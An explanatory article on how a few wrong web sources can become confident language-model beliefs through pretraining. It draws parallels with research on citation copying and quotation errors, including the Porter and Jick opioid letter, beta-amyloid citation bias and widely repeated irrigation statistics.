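# How a small number of wrong sources becomes a confident model belief

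## What is a model's belief, and how does web text become one?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its factual content from its corpus, the huge collection of documents its developers train it on, much of which comes from the open web. Some of those documents are wrong. On a well-covered subject, correct pages usually far outnumber the wrong ones, but on an obscure subject a few bad pages may be all there is. For example, models have used "vegetative electron microscopy" as if it were an ordinary laboratory term, though it names no real technique.

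Long before language models existed, scholars copied weak or misquoted claims from one another until the claims were accepted as fact. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, have traced how this happens. Comparing it with what happens in a language model requires explaining how a model learns from text and what it means for a model to hold one version of a claim rather than another.

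### Pretraining and the loss

The first and largest stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model works through the corpus and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given the start of a text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens.

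The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets it out in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\log p_\theta\left(X^{(i)}_k \mid X^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of documents, and $K_i$ is the length of document $i$ in tokens. $X^{(i)}_k$ is the $k$-th token of that document, and $X^{(i)}_{<k}$ is everything before it. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Because of the negative logarithm, a token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a large amount if the model gave it a tiny probability. No term in the formula represents whether a document is true.

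Suppose that ten documents contain the words "The Arden bridge opened in". Seven continue with 1931 and three with 1913. Treat each year as one token, write $q$ for the probability the model gives to 1931, and leave $1-q$ for 1913. At this point in the text the ten documents add

$$-7\log q - 3\log(1-q)$$

to the loss. With natural logarithms that comes to 6.93 when $q$ is 0.5, 6.11 when it is 0.7, 7.65 when it is 0.9 and 13.89 when it is 0.99. Setting the derivative to zero gives $7/q = 3/(1-q)$, so the minimum lies at exactly $q = 0.7$. A model that bet everything on the majority would pay an unlimited penalty on the other three documents. The arithmetic is the same whichever year is right, and the same if the seven documents all copied a single typing error.

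Frequency matching means giving each version of a claim a probability equal to its share of the relevant text. The loss rewards this, but real models only approximate it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to reproduce its training distribution perfectly. Documents also differ in what precedes the disputed date, so a model can learn that one kind of website tends to give 1931 and another kind 1913. A user's question may resemble one kind more than the other.

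Kalai and colleagues call the copying of corpus errors "garbage in, garbage out" and treat it separately from their main subject, which is errors that would occur even if every training document were accurate. Their theorems show that a model would still make such errors, for example by inventing a birthday for a person the corpus barely mentions. Because the theorems assume accurate text, they don't show how readily a model copies errors from its training documents.

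### How researchers measure a belief

Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is a live dispute in philosophy. The measurements get by with a narrower notion: a model belief is a consistent preference for one version of a claim over its rivals, across different questions and wordings. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, express the preference as a difference of log-probabilities:

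$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ the true completion and $y^-$ a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. A positive value means the model gives the true completion the higher probability. If the Arden bridge did open in 1931, the frequency-matching model scores $\log 0.7 - \log 0.3$, or about 0.85.

The measure tends to favor shorter answers. Researchers score an answer of several tokens by adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, and each extra token can only lower the total. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, traced a slight apparent preference for false answers to this bias, since the false completions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter.

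He also found a subtler fault in any test that compares only two completions. Say half the documents give the right answer and the other half scatter over $N$ different wrong ones. A frequency-matching model gives the right answer 0.5 and each wrong answer $0.5/N$. The right answer then beats any single rival, although the model has done nothing but reproduce the proportions in its text. Krestnikov's remedy is to count the whole wrong side together:

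$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

When every problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, frequency matching scores exactly 0.5 on this measure, whatever $N$ is. Independent errors split the probability of a wrong answer among different answers, while errors copied from one source concentrate it on a single answer.

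A single prompt is also not enough to show what a model believes. A model might complete "The Arden bridge opened in" with 1931 and still agree with a user who asks whether it opened in 1913. Churina and colleagues therefore wrote each of their facts in several styles, from encyclopedia entry to forum post, and in several formats, including direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They also let the models answer freely and sorted the replies into correct, false and ambiguous. Free answers are what users see, but log-probabilities show changes that free answers can hide, since an answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still the most likely one.

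The best reason to say that a model has beliefs is that its answers to different prompts agree. For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 requests about each of 500 cases. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision, and others for a bet at stated odds. They repeated this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing a hidden-role game called Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. It ranked those responses correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. However, the models were judging cases described in the prompt, not recalling facts from training. The finding justifies using the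 word "belief", but it doesn't explain where any particular belief came from.

Two beliefs can have equal probability but differ in stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. They consider all the other statements the model does not reject, and define a belief's stability as the fraction of them that, when taken as given, leave support for the belief above a threshold. They estimated stability with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Across 12 models and three subjects, a belief's own probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs of matched probability, the less stable ones changed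 more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. An error learned from a few pages could therefore score as high as a well-supported fact on the log-probability measure and still give way sooner in conversation.

### Two meanings of confidence

In this field, "confidence" can mean either the probability a model gives its answer or the certainty it expresses in words, as in "I am 95% sure". The model generates that sentence token by token, like any other, and the stated figure need not match the probability it gives the answer.

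A model's stated confidence often differs from the probability it assigns to its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that in a group of small models, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability of the answer tokens. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, token probability scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

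A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. To measure this for free-form answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered without first reasoning at length. Many of the models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident.

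Nakkiran and colleagues use the pretraining loss to explain why base models are calibrated. If a model's answers at 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They proved part of this argument and assumed the rest, but their experiments matched its predictions.

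A well-calibrated model can still be confident in an error that its sources share. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model that is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong on one in twenty of them. A false claim that the corpus repeats without contradiction can easily be one of those errors, because training fits the model to the text, including its authors' mistakes.

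### From web page to answer

A wrong page can reach an answer through training or through retrieval. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question, for example by web search, and gives the model their text along with the question. If someone corrects the page, or it drops out of the search results, the error from that source goes away too. An error absorbed in training stays in the model's parameters even after the page is gone, and the answer doesn't show where it came from. Anyone studying what a model has absorbed must therefore rule out retrieval. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, got three wrong titles, and recorded that none of the systems had searched the web.

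Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages going back to 2008. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) stresses that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, since the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to. The Olmo 3 developers took 252.6 billion documents from it and cut them to 38.8 billion with filters for spam, length, stray symbols, repetition and language. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and then removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. The developers later repeated some of the documents that a quality classifier had scored highly, so how often a claim appears in training can differ a good deal from how often it appears online.

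Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce identical digital fingerprints. To find near-copies, developers compare overlapping runs of tokens, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further check that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions separating two documents. Neither method catches a page that restates a claim in different words, because the page shares too little text with the original.

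Lightly reworded copies of a passage can escape deduplication. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, hid ten copies of a 100-token passage in a book and trained a small model on it, repeating this for 100 passages. They then tried to detect from the model's behaviour whether it had seen each passage. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, detection scored 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when four tokens differed from copy to copy, and 0.59 when the passage appeared only once. Spreading the changes evenly through the passage would get the altered copies past common filters with little loss of memorization. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, reports on later work by the same group, which found that passages with 1,000 exact duplicates in real training data also had more than 20,000 altered ones that standard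 duplicate detection misses. These studies measure memory for wording, not belief in a claim, but they show that deduplication cannot be relied on to reduce a much-copied statement to a single appearance.

A few wrong pages can be a tiny share of a training corpus and still contain nearly everything it has on a subject. Olmo 3's final pretraining mix held 3.87 billion documents, so ten pages repeating one mistake would make up about one document in 387 million. But the loss scores each token given the text before it, and pages about other things do little to help predict the opening date of an obscure bridge. If only those ten pages mention the date, they are all the evidence the corpus has for it.

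## How often do citations misreport their sources, and how do the mistakes get copied?

When researchers check scholarly papers against the sources they cite, they find that roughly one cited statement in six doesn't match its source. This happens even though papers should be among the most reliable documents in a training corpus, because they name a source for most factual statements and any reader can look it up.

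In bibliometrics, a quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the statement it is attached to, even if that statement is a paraphrase. A citation error is a mistake in the details of the reference, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number. It may make the source hard to find, but it does not affect whether the source supports the statement.

Researchers grade quotation errors as major or minor. An error is major when the source contradicts the statement that cites it, is unrelated to it or fails to support it. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, describes a paper that called its human subjects' blood lead too low to suggest kidney trouble, but cited a study of rats in which kidney trouble persisted after blood lead had returned to normal. An error is minor when the statement is slightly off but keeps the source's meaning. For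 example, one author wrote of 42 patients when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Mogull also treats overgeneralization as minor, such as citing a study of breast cancer for a claim about cancer in general.

### Error rates in medicine

Researchers measure the error rate by sampling references from journals, reading the cited works and judging whether each one supports the statement that cites it. Three reviews have pooled such studies for medicine. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at 25.4%, and Mogull put it at 14.5%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) put it at 16.9%, based on 46 studies and 32,074 quotations.

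| Review | Studies | All errors | Major | Minor | Citing a review instead of the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% | Included in minor errors where the original studies did so |
| Mogull | 15 | 14.5% | 9.4% | 5.1% | 10.4%, kept separate |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 5.3%, included in all errors |

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from the denominator. A paper lists each reference once but may cite it in several places. Many of the original studies counted wrong quotations and then divided by the number of references. Mogull had 804 errors and 3,337 references, or 0.241 errors per reference, which is close to the 2015 figure. But four of his studies had counted both quotations and references, and they averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. He used that average to fill in the missing counts and estimated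 that the 3,337 references stood for 5,535 quotations. Dividing 804 by 5,535 gives an error rate of 14.5%.

The correction may lower the error rate too much. Baethge and Jergas applied a similar correction to 22 studies and got a rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the 24 studies that needed no estimate. They take the difference as a sign that their method is conservative. Some of the older studies recorded at most one error per reference, so dividing their error counts by the total number of quotations would lower the rate.

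The reviews also differ in what they count as an error. The 2015 estimate includes secondary quotations, which cite one paper, such as a review article, for a finding that belongs to another. The finding may be accurate, but readers can't check it at the source, and any mistake in the cited paper passes to the new one. Without secondary quotations, the estimate falls from 25.4% to 21.5%.

Authors have not become more careful, even though the estimated error rate fell from 25.4% in 2015 to 16.9% in 2025. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies with their new method, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend across quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Nearly all of those papers predate the wide use of chatbots, so these are rates for human authors.

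Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopedic journals that found overall rates of 34.2% and 17.9%, but similar rates for the two journals they both covered. Raters' judgement also matters, mainly for minor errors. In one study, agreement between raters on minor errors was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate of major errors, roughly 8 to 12%, is therefore more reliable. Citation errors also occur outside medicine. Jergas and Baethge cite an ecology study in which 7.2% of 306 references did not support the statements they were cited for.

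Many of these errors affect a paper's argument. In an earlier study, Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the paper's message and 74% as moderately important.

### Misprints as evidence of copying

An error rate doesn't show whether authors misread the source themselves or copied the mistake from an earlier paper. Two people can misread a passage in the same way, so a repeated misprint in a page number is better evidence of copying. There are many ways to get a page number wrong, and two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

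In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used a citation database to check citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless for mistakes in the volume, page number and year. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 were misprinted, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's first report put the probability of repeating a misprint by accident at one in 10,000. That is too low, since there are only 36 ways to change one digit of a four-digit page number. Their later paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, used a more realistic one in fifty, because a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. At that rate, a given misprint should appear about four times among 196 misprints. For one to appear 78 times by chance, about 40% of the people who made a slip would have had to make the same one.

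Each repeat of an existing misprint therefore points to an author who copied the reference. That accounts for 151 of the 196. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had taken the details from the original paper. Write $D$ for the number of distinct misprints, $T$ for the total number, and $R$ for the share of citing authors who consulted the original:

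$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

This applies a result about 196 faulty references to all 4,300 references, which is reasonable if authors who copied a correct reference were no more likely to check it than those who copied a faulty one.

The ratio is too generous to the authors, because some of the 45 original slips probably happened during copying. To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled citing as a random process. Each new author finds the paper through a randomly chosen earlier citation. With probability $R$ the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the earlier citation. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability $M$. After $N$ citations there are about $NM$ distinct misprints, and the share of citations with any misprint settles at the value where

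$$\frac{T}{N} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\frac{T}{N}$$

The first term on the right represents new misprints. The second represents old ones that authors copy without a further slip. Setting $M = D/N$ and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T}\times\frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196}\times\frac{4104}{4255} \approx 0.22$$

The formula assumes that the share of misprints has had time to stabilize, and correcting for that lowers the result to 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury then studied twelve well-known physics papers, which together had 914 misprinted citations and 248 distinct misprints, a ratio of 0.27. Simulations of the model, using the same $R$ for all twelve papers, gave a best estimate of 18% for $R$ and a 95% probability that it was below 34%. The researchers concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90% of their references from other papers' lists.

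Copying also made faulty references more common. Papers citing Kosterlitz and Thouless contained 45 original slips, about 1% of the citations, but copying raised the share of wrong citations to 4.6%. Authors copied the correct reference too, and even the most common misprint made up less than 2% of the total. A corpus containing all these papers would include that misprint 78 times, with nothing to show that one person made it and the others copied it.

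### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

Simkin and Roychowdhury tested several objections to their count. Authors sometimes repeat their own misprints in later papers, and counting these repeats only once raises the ratio for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 0.23 to 0.29. The database also introduced some mistakes. They looked up 88 apparently misprinted citations in the original articles and found that 16 were correct. Neither problem is large enough to account for most of the repeats.

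Findings from twelve famous papers are hard to generalize, because authors are more likely to come across a paper directly, and not in a reference list, when it has few citations. Those authors have no list to copy from. Allowing for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that, on average across the papers of one physics journal, about a third of citing authors consulted the original.

The title *Read before you cite!* makes a stronger accusation, that the copiers had not read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much work as typing it from the original, so a reader had little reason to copy. They also argued that someone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. These arguments have some force, but a physicist could have read the paper years earlier and then copied the reference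 from the nearest list while finishing a manuscript. Jergas and Baethge raise the same objection, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concede in their second study that they can't rigorously prove that the copiers hadn't read the paper. Conversely, an author can take a reference from a paper's first page without reading further.

The misprints are good evidence of where authors got their references, but much weaker evidence of what they had read. Copied wording is better evidence of how wrong claims spread. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a 1995 study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage by the philosopher Ortega that the sociologists Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, and six of them had all three distortions. The sample is tiny, but in these six papers the mistakes were copied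 along with the reference.

### The Porter and Jick letter

The best-known misquotation in medicine involves a five-sentence letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of a drug-monitoring program at Boston University Medical Center, published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. They had searched the program's files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those 11,882, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and judged one of the four to be major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of addiction, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

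Four cases among 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. The letter gives no doses, no length of treatment and no description of how anyone checked for addiction. Its data cover only patients in hospital, not people who take opioids at home for months or years.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each one portrayed the letter's conclusions. Of the citing papers, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital, which limits its conclusions. At least 322 papers, more than half of the total, must have done both. For comparison, 11 other letters from the same period of the journal had a median of 11 citations.

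Some errors were much worse than an omission. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints examples that Leung and colleagues collected. A 1998 paper stated that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". A 1994 paper assumed that the patients had cancer, which the letter does not mention. In 2014, authors were still calling the letter a study.

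The usual way of grading citation errors works poorly here. An author who wrote that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids was repeating the letter's title almost word for word. A strict rater might call omitting the hospital setting a minor overgeneralization, like citing a breast cancer study for cancer in general. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for back pain needs to know that the patients were in hospital.

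The title may also explain how so many authors made the same mistake without copying one another, since anyone who saw only the reference would have come away with the general claim. Some authors probably did copy. David Juurlink, one of Leung's co-authors, told The Daily Beast that many citing authors had clearly not read the letter, and that several had cited a recent article that cited it. He said that even in 2008, reading the letter meant going to a library. His account of the copying is a judgement from reading the papers, and the published counts do not separate copied misquotations from independent ones.

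Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction, but their citation count can't establish that. Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, and its manufacturer pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Industry promotion, as well as carelessness, helped spread the letter. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, an analysis of industry documents, lists it among the articles that the industry used to present prescribed opioids as rarely addictive. The journal printed the letter in 1980 and added an editor's note in 2017, according to CBS News.

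### Can language models check quotations?

Journals rarely check quotations by hand because doing so means finding the source, reading it and often knowing the field. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, tested whether three OpenAI models could do this checking. They collected 250 statements from journal articles, each with its cited reference. Experts judged that the reference fully supported 124 of the statements, partly supported 14 and did not support 112. The models had to assign the same three labels. In some runs they had only the title of the cited work, and in others they also had its abstract, selected excerpts or the whole document.

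GPT-4 Turbo did best, labeling 70% of the statements correctly when given the title, abstract and excerpts. It recognized 83.9% of the unsupported statements but only 62.9% of the fully supported ones. GPT-4o, given titles and abstracts, caught 92% of the unsupported statements but accepted only 13.7% of the fully supported ones. Zhang and Abernethy found that both models treated small differences from the source as faults, although researchers routinely rephrase and generalize what they cite. For example, GPT-4 Turbo marked down a sentence about a class of chemical reagents because the sentence named copper as a catalyst and the source did not.

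Such strictness would produce many false alarms in practice, because unsupported statements are much rarer in journals than they were in the test. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 quotations, of which 80 have major errors and 920 are sound. At GPT-4 Turbo's best rates, the model would label 67 of the 80 as unsupported, but it would also deny full approval to about 341 of the sound ones. The editor could reduce the false alarms by ignoring the "partially substantiated" label, but would then miss some real errors.

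All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so these figures are a historical baseline, not a measure of current models' ability. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, describes her team's work on the same problem, which includes work on a collection of expert-labeled biomedical citations and on using language models to find quotation errors.

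A better model would still check only whether a statement matches its source. It would pass an accurate quotation from a source that is wrong, and it would have nothing to check a statement against if a language model had invented the reference. It would also need the full text of the source. A model given only the title of Porter and Jick's letter could reasonably have approved the claim in those 439 papers, because only the letter's text mentions that the patients were in hospital.

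## How does a claim with little evidence become an accepted fact?

To study how a whole field comes to accept a claim, researchers collect the documents that state it and map the citations between them. Checking quotations one at a time doesn't show this, though it does show that roughly one in six doesn't match its source.

### Mapping the citations behind a claim

Such a map is a claim-specific citation network. Each document is a node, and each citation given for the claim is an edge pointing from the citing document to the cited one. The map leaves out the documents' other citations.

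A citation path is a chain of one or more citations. If document A cites B for the claim and B cites C, the network has two citations but three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. If only C contains data, A's support for the claim rests entirely on C, however reputable B seems.

Citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another, multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, they produce 45 citations and 1,013 paths. An eleventh paper adds ten citations and roughly doubles the paths, to 2,036. This growth can happen without any new experiments, so a high path count indicates how heavily authors rely on one another.

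### Beta amyloid in muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, applied this method to a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim, with 675 citations between them and 220,553 citation paths supporting it. The critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths.

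He then ranked the papers by authority, using the kind of calculation search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The top ten papers all treated the claim as true, but only four had data on whether patients' muscle contains the protein. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Of the 214 citations to papers with data, 94% went to the four supportive papers, about 50 each, and 6% went to the six critical papers, about two each. Greenberg calls this systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim citation bias. Two of the neglected papers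 came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so the bias was against the findings rather than the people who reported them.

To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. Citation choices alone could therefore produce the lopsided ranking, but the simulation does not show what researchers would have believed if they had cited both sides.

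Amplification is the spread of a claim through documents that present no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations increased sevenfold, and the number of chains formed by these citations increased 777-fold. One review article with no data of its own was part of 63% of all chains, compared with 2% for a typical paper. Four reviews by the same research group were part of 95%. Authors could have avoided this by citing the experiments directly.

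Greenberg's third category is invention, in which citation creates a fact that the cited works don't establish. One form is transmutation, in which citation alone turns a hedged statement into a plain fact. An early paper suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unhedged claim that the deposits come before other damage to the fibres. In total, 27 papers made some version of this secondary claim, with 37 citations to support it. Nine of these were dead-end citations, to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

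A claim can also gain support through citation diversion, which means citing a work as support for a claim that the work disputes. One laboratory found neither beta amyloid nor the molecule it comes from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this result as confirmation. Later papers cited those three, and over the next ten years the mistaken citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

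Greenberg offers several explanations, and none requires dishonesty. A positive result gives authors more to keep writing about than a failure to find a protein does. Many authors may never have seen the critical papers, since no review mentioned them. Researchers also had reason to go along with the accepted view, because funders look for a strong hypothesis grounded in the existing literature. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications that discussed the claim and found citation bias or invention in eight.

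The beta amyloid case is extreme. In *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* (2019), Urlings, Duyx and colleagues studied 169 publications on this chemical, which is used in plastics. Studies that reported harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies that did not. They also describe a review of 52 investigations of citation bias, of which 29 found it, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. Citations can also amplify a claim when there is no contrary data to ignore. In *Pseudoaddiction* (2015), Greene and Chambers looked for evidence for the idea that pain patients who seem addicted to opioids may simply need more pain relief. They found 224 articles that discussed the idea, none of which had tested it empirically.

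### Irrigation, 40% and 70%

Two of the most repeated claims in environmental research are that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Authors usually cite them at the start of an introduction to show why the study matters. The World Bank has also cited the 70% figure in arguing that water will have to move from irrigation to industry and households, and a widely used computer model of the land surface uses the figure as an input.

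Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced both numbers through 3,693 documents published from 1966 to 2024. They searched the full text of publications, checked whether each result made the claim, and then followed the citations given for it. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the numbers contained original data.

| | 40% of crops | 70% of withdrawals |
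|---|---|---|
| Documents | 768 | 2,925 |
| Paths ending in a document without the claim (dead ends) | 40% | 30% |
| Paths ending in a document that states the claim with no source or data | 40% | 30% |
| Paths that turn a hedged claim into a plain fact | 9% | 9% |
| Recalculated range | 18–50% | 45–90% |

Puy and colleagues add the shares for the two kinds of ending and conclude that amplification accounts for about 80% of the crop network and 60% of the water network. They consider this conservative because another 11% of paths ended in documents they couldn't obtain. However, the two sums may be too high. The formula in their methods section divides the number of documents that lead to each kind of ending by the total number of documents, so a document that cites one source of each kind would count twice.

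The dead ends include prominent publications. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations water report for the 40% figure, which the report doesn't contain. Another paper cited 23 sources for the 70% figure. Eight of those were dead ends, and 39 citation paths starting from the paper never reached original data. A reader would reasonably take 23 references as unusually solid support.

The irrigation numbers spread somewhat differently from the beta amyloid claim. The papers Greenberg studied averaged nearly three citations each about the claim, and most citation paths ran through a few reviews. Both irrigation networks have fewer citations than documents. Many authors gave one source or none, and about 30% of the documents were endpoints, which cited nothing further for the claim. Readers who don't trace the citations can mistake these hundreds of endpoints for independent confirmations.

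The documents with the earliest data had almost no influence. For the crop figure, the earliest was a book by the hydrologist L'vovich, first published in Russian in 1974. He estimated that irrigation would need to supply 40% of *grain* in 2000. His forecast has a single citation in the network.

Authors also changed the claims as they passed them on. One reported irrigation's share of food as 40%, although the cited source gave 40 to 45%. Others confused withdrawals with consumption. Much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, so consuming 70% of the supply would be far more serious than withdrawing it. Authors dropped a hedge in 9% of paths and added one in about 8%, so in this case, at least, repeated citation did not make the wording steadily more certain.

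A much larger study, *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025), found that papers report a claim slightly less faithfully when they also cite someone else's version of it. The study used a trained model to score how faithfully citing sentences matched the findings they reported, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary that had cited the original, and these papers scored 0.06 lower on average. When the intermediary's own citation was less faithful, the later paper's tended to be less faithful too. However, citing an intermediary doesn't prove that an author relied on it, and the scores combine harmless rephrasing with real error. The result is best read as a slight general tendency, in which cases as extreme as beta amyloid are rare.

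### Poor sourcing and truth

A claim can spread through bad citations and still be roughly right. Puy and colleagues therefore recalculated both numbers from the available datasets and models. For grain, the share grown under irrigation is

$$p = 100 \times \frac{y_{\mathrm{irr}}\,a_{\mathrm{irr}}}{y_{\mathrm{irr}}\,a_{\mathrm{irr}} + y_{\mathrm{non}}\,a_{\mathrm{non}}}$$

where $y$ is the yield per hectare, $a$ is the area, and the subscripts stand for irrigated and non-irrigated land. The largest uncertainty is the area of non-irrigated land, which estimates put anywhere from 700 to 1,600 million hectares. Take 350 million hectares of irrigated land, with wheat yields of 4.5 tons per hectare on irrigated land and 3.5 on the rest, all near the middle of the published ranges. The irrigated share is then 39% with the smallest estimate of non-irrigated land and 22% with the largest.

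In the simulations for wheat and maize, the share ranged from 18 to 50% and was below 40% in four out of five, so the familiar 40% is possible but probably too high. For water, the simulations ranged from 45 to 90%, with 95% of them between 70 and 85%. The familiar 70% is therefore at the low end of the likely values. It is also close to the weighted average in Aquastat, the United Nations database that authors most often cite for the figure. People who repeated the 70% figure without checking it passed on a reasonable estimate, but with far more precision than the data allow.

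Aquastat is weaker support for the crop figure. Its average is near 40%, but it has data for only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and has carried nearly all the values forward from 1995. In the University of Birmingham's *Widely cited stat on global water and food security 'hearsay'*, Puy suggests that the two numbers spread because they provoke strong emotions and make a complicated subject seem simple. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

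When colorectal cancer spreads to the lungs, surgeons sometimes remove the new tumours, assuming that almost no patient would otherwise live five years. Treasure's *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) describes a citation analysis of 51 studies of the operation, modelled on Greenberg's. The one small study that had compared patients with and without surgery, and cast doubt on the benefit, was cited twice, while a 1944 lecture with almost no bearing on the subject was cited 14 times. Treasure thinks authors must have copied the reference from one another, since nothing in the lecture's title would lead anyone to it.

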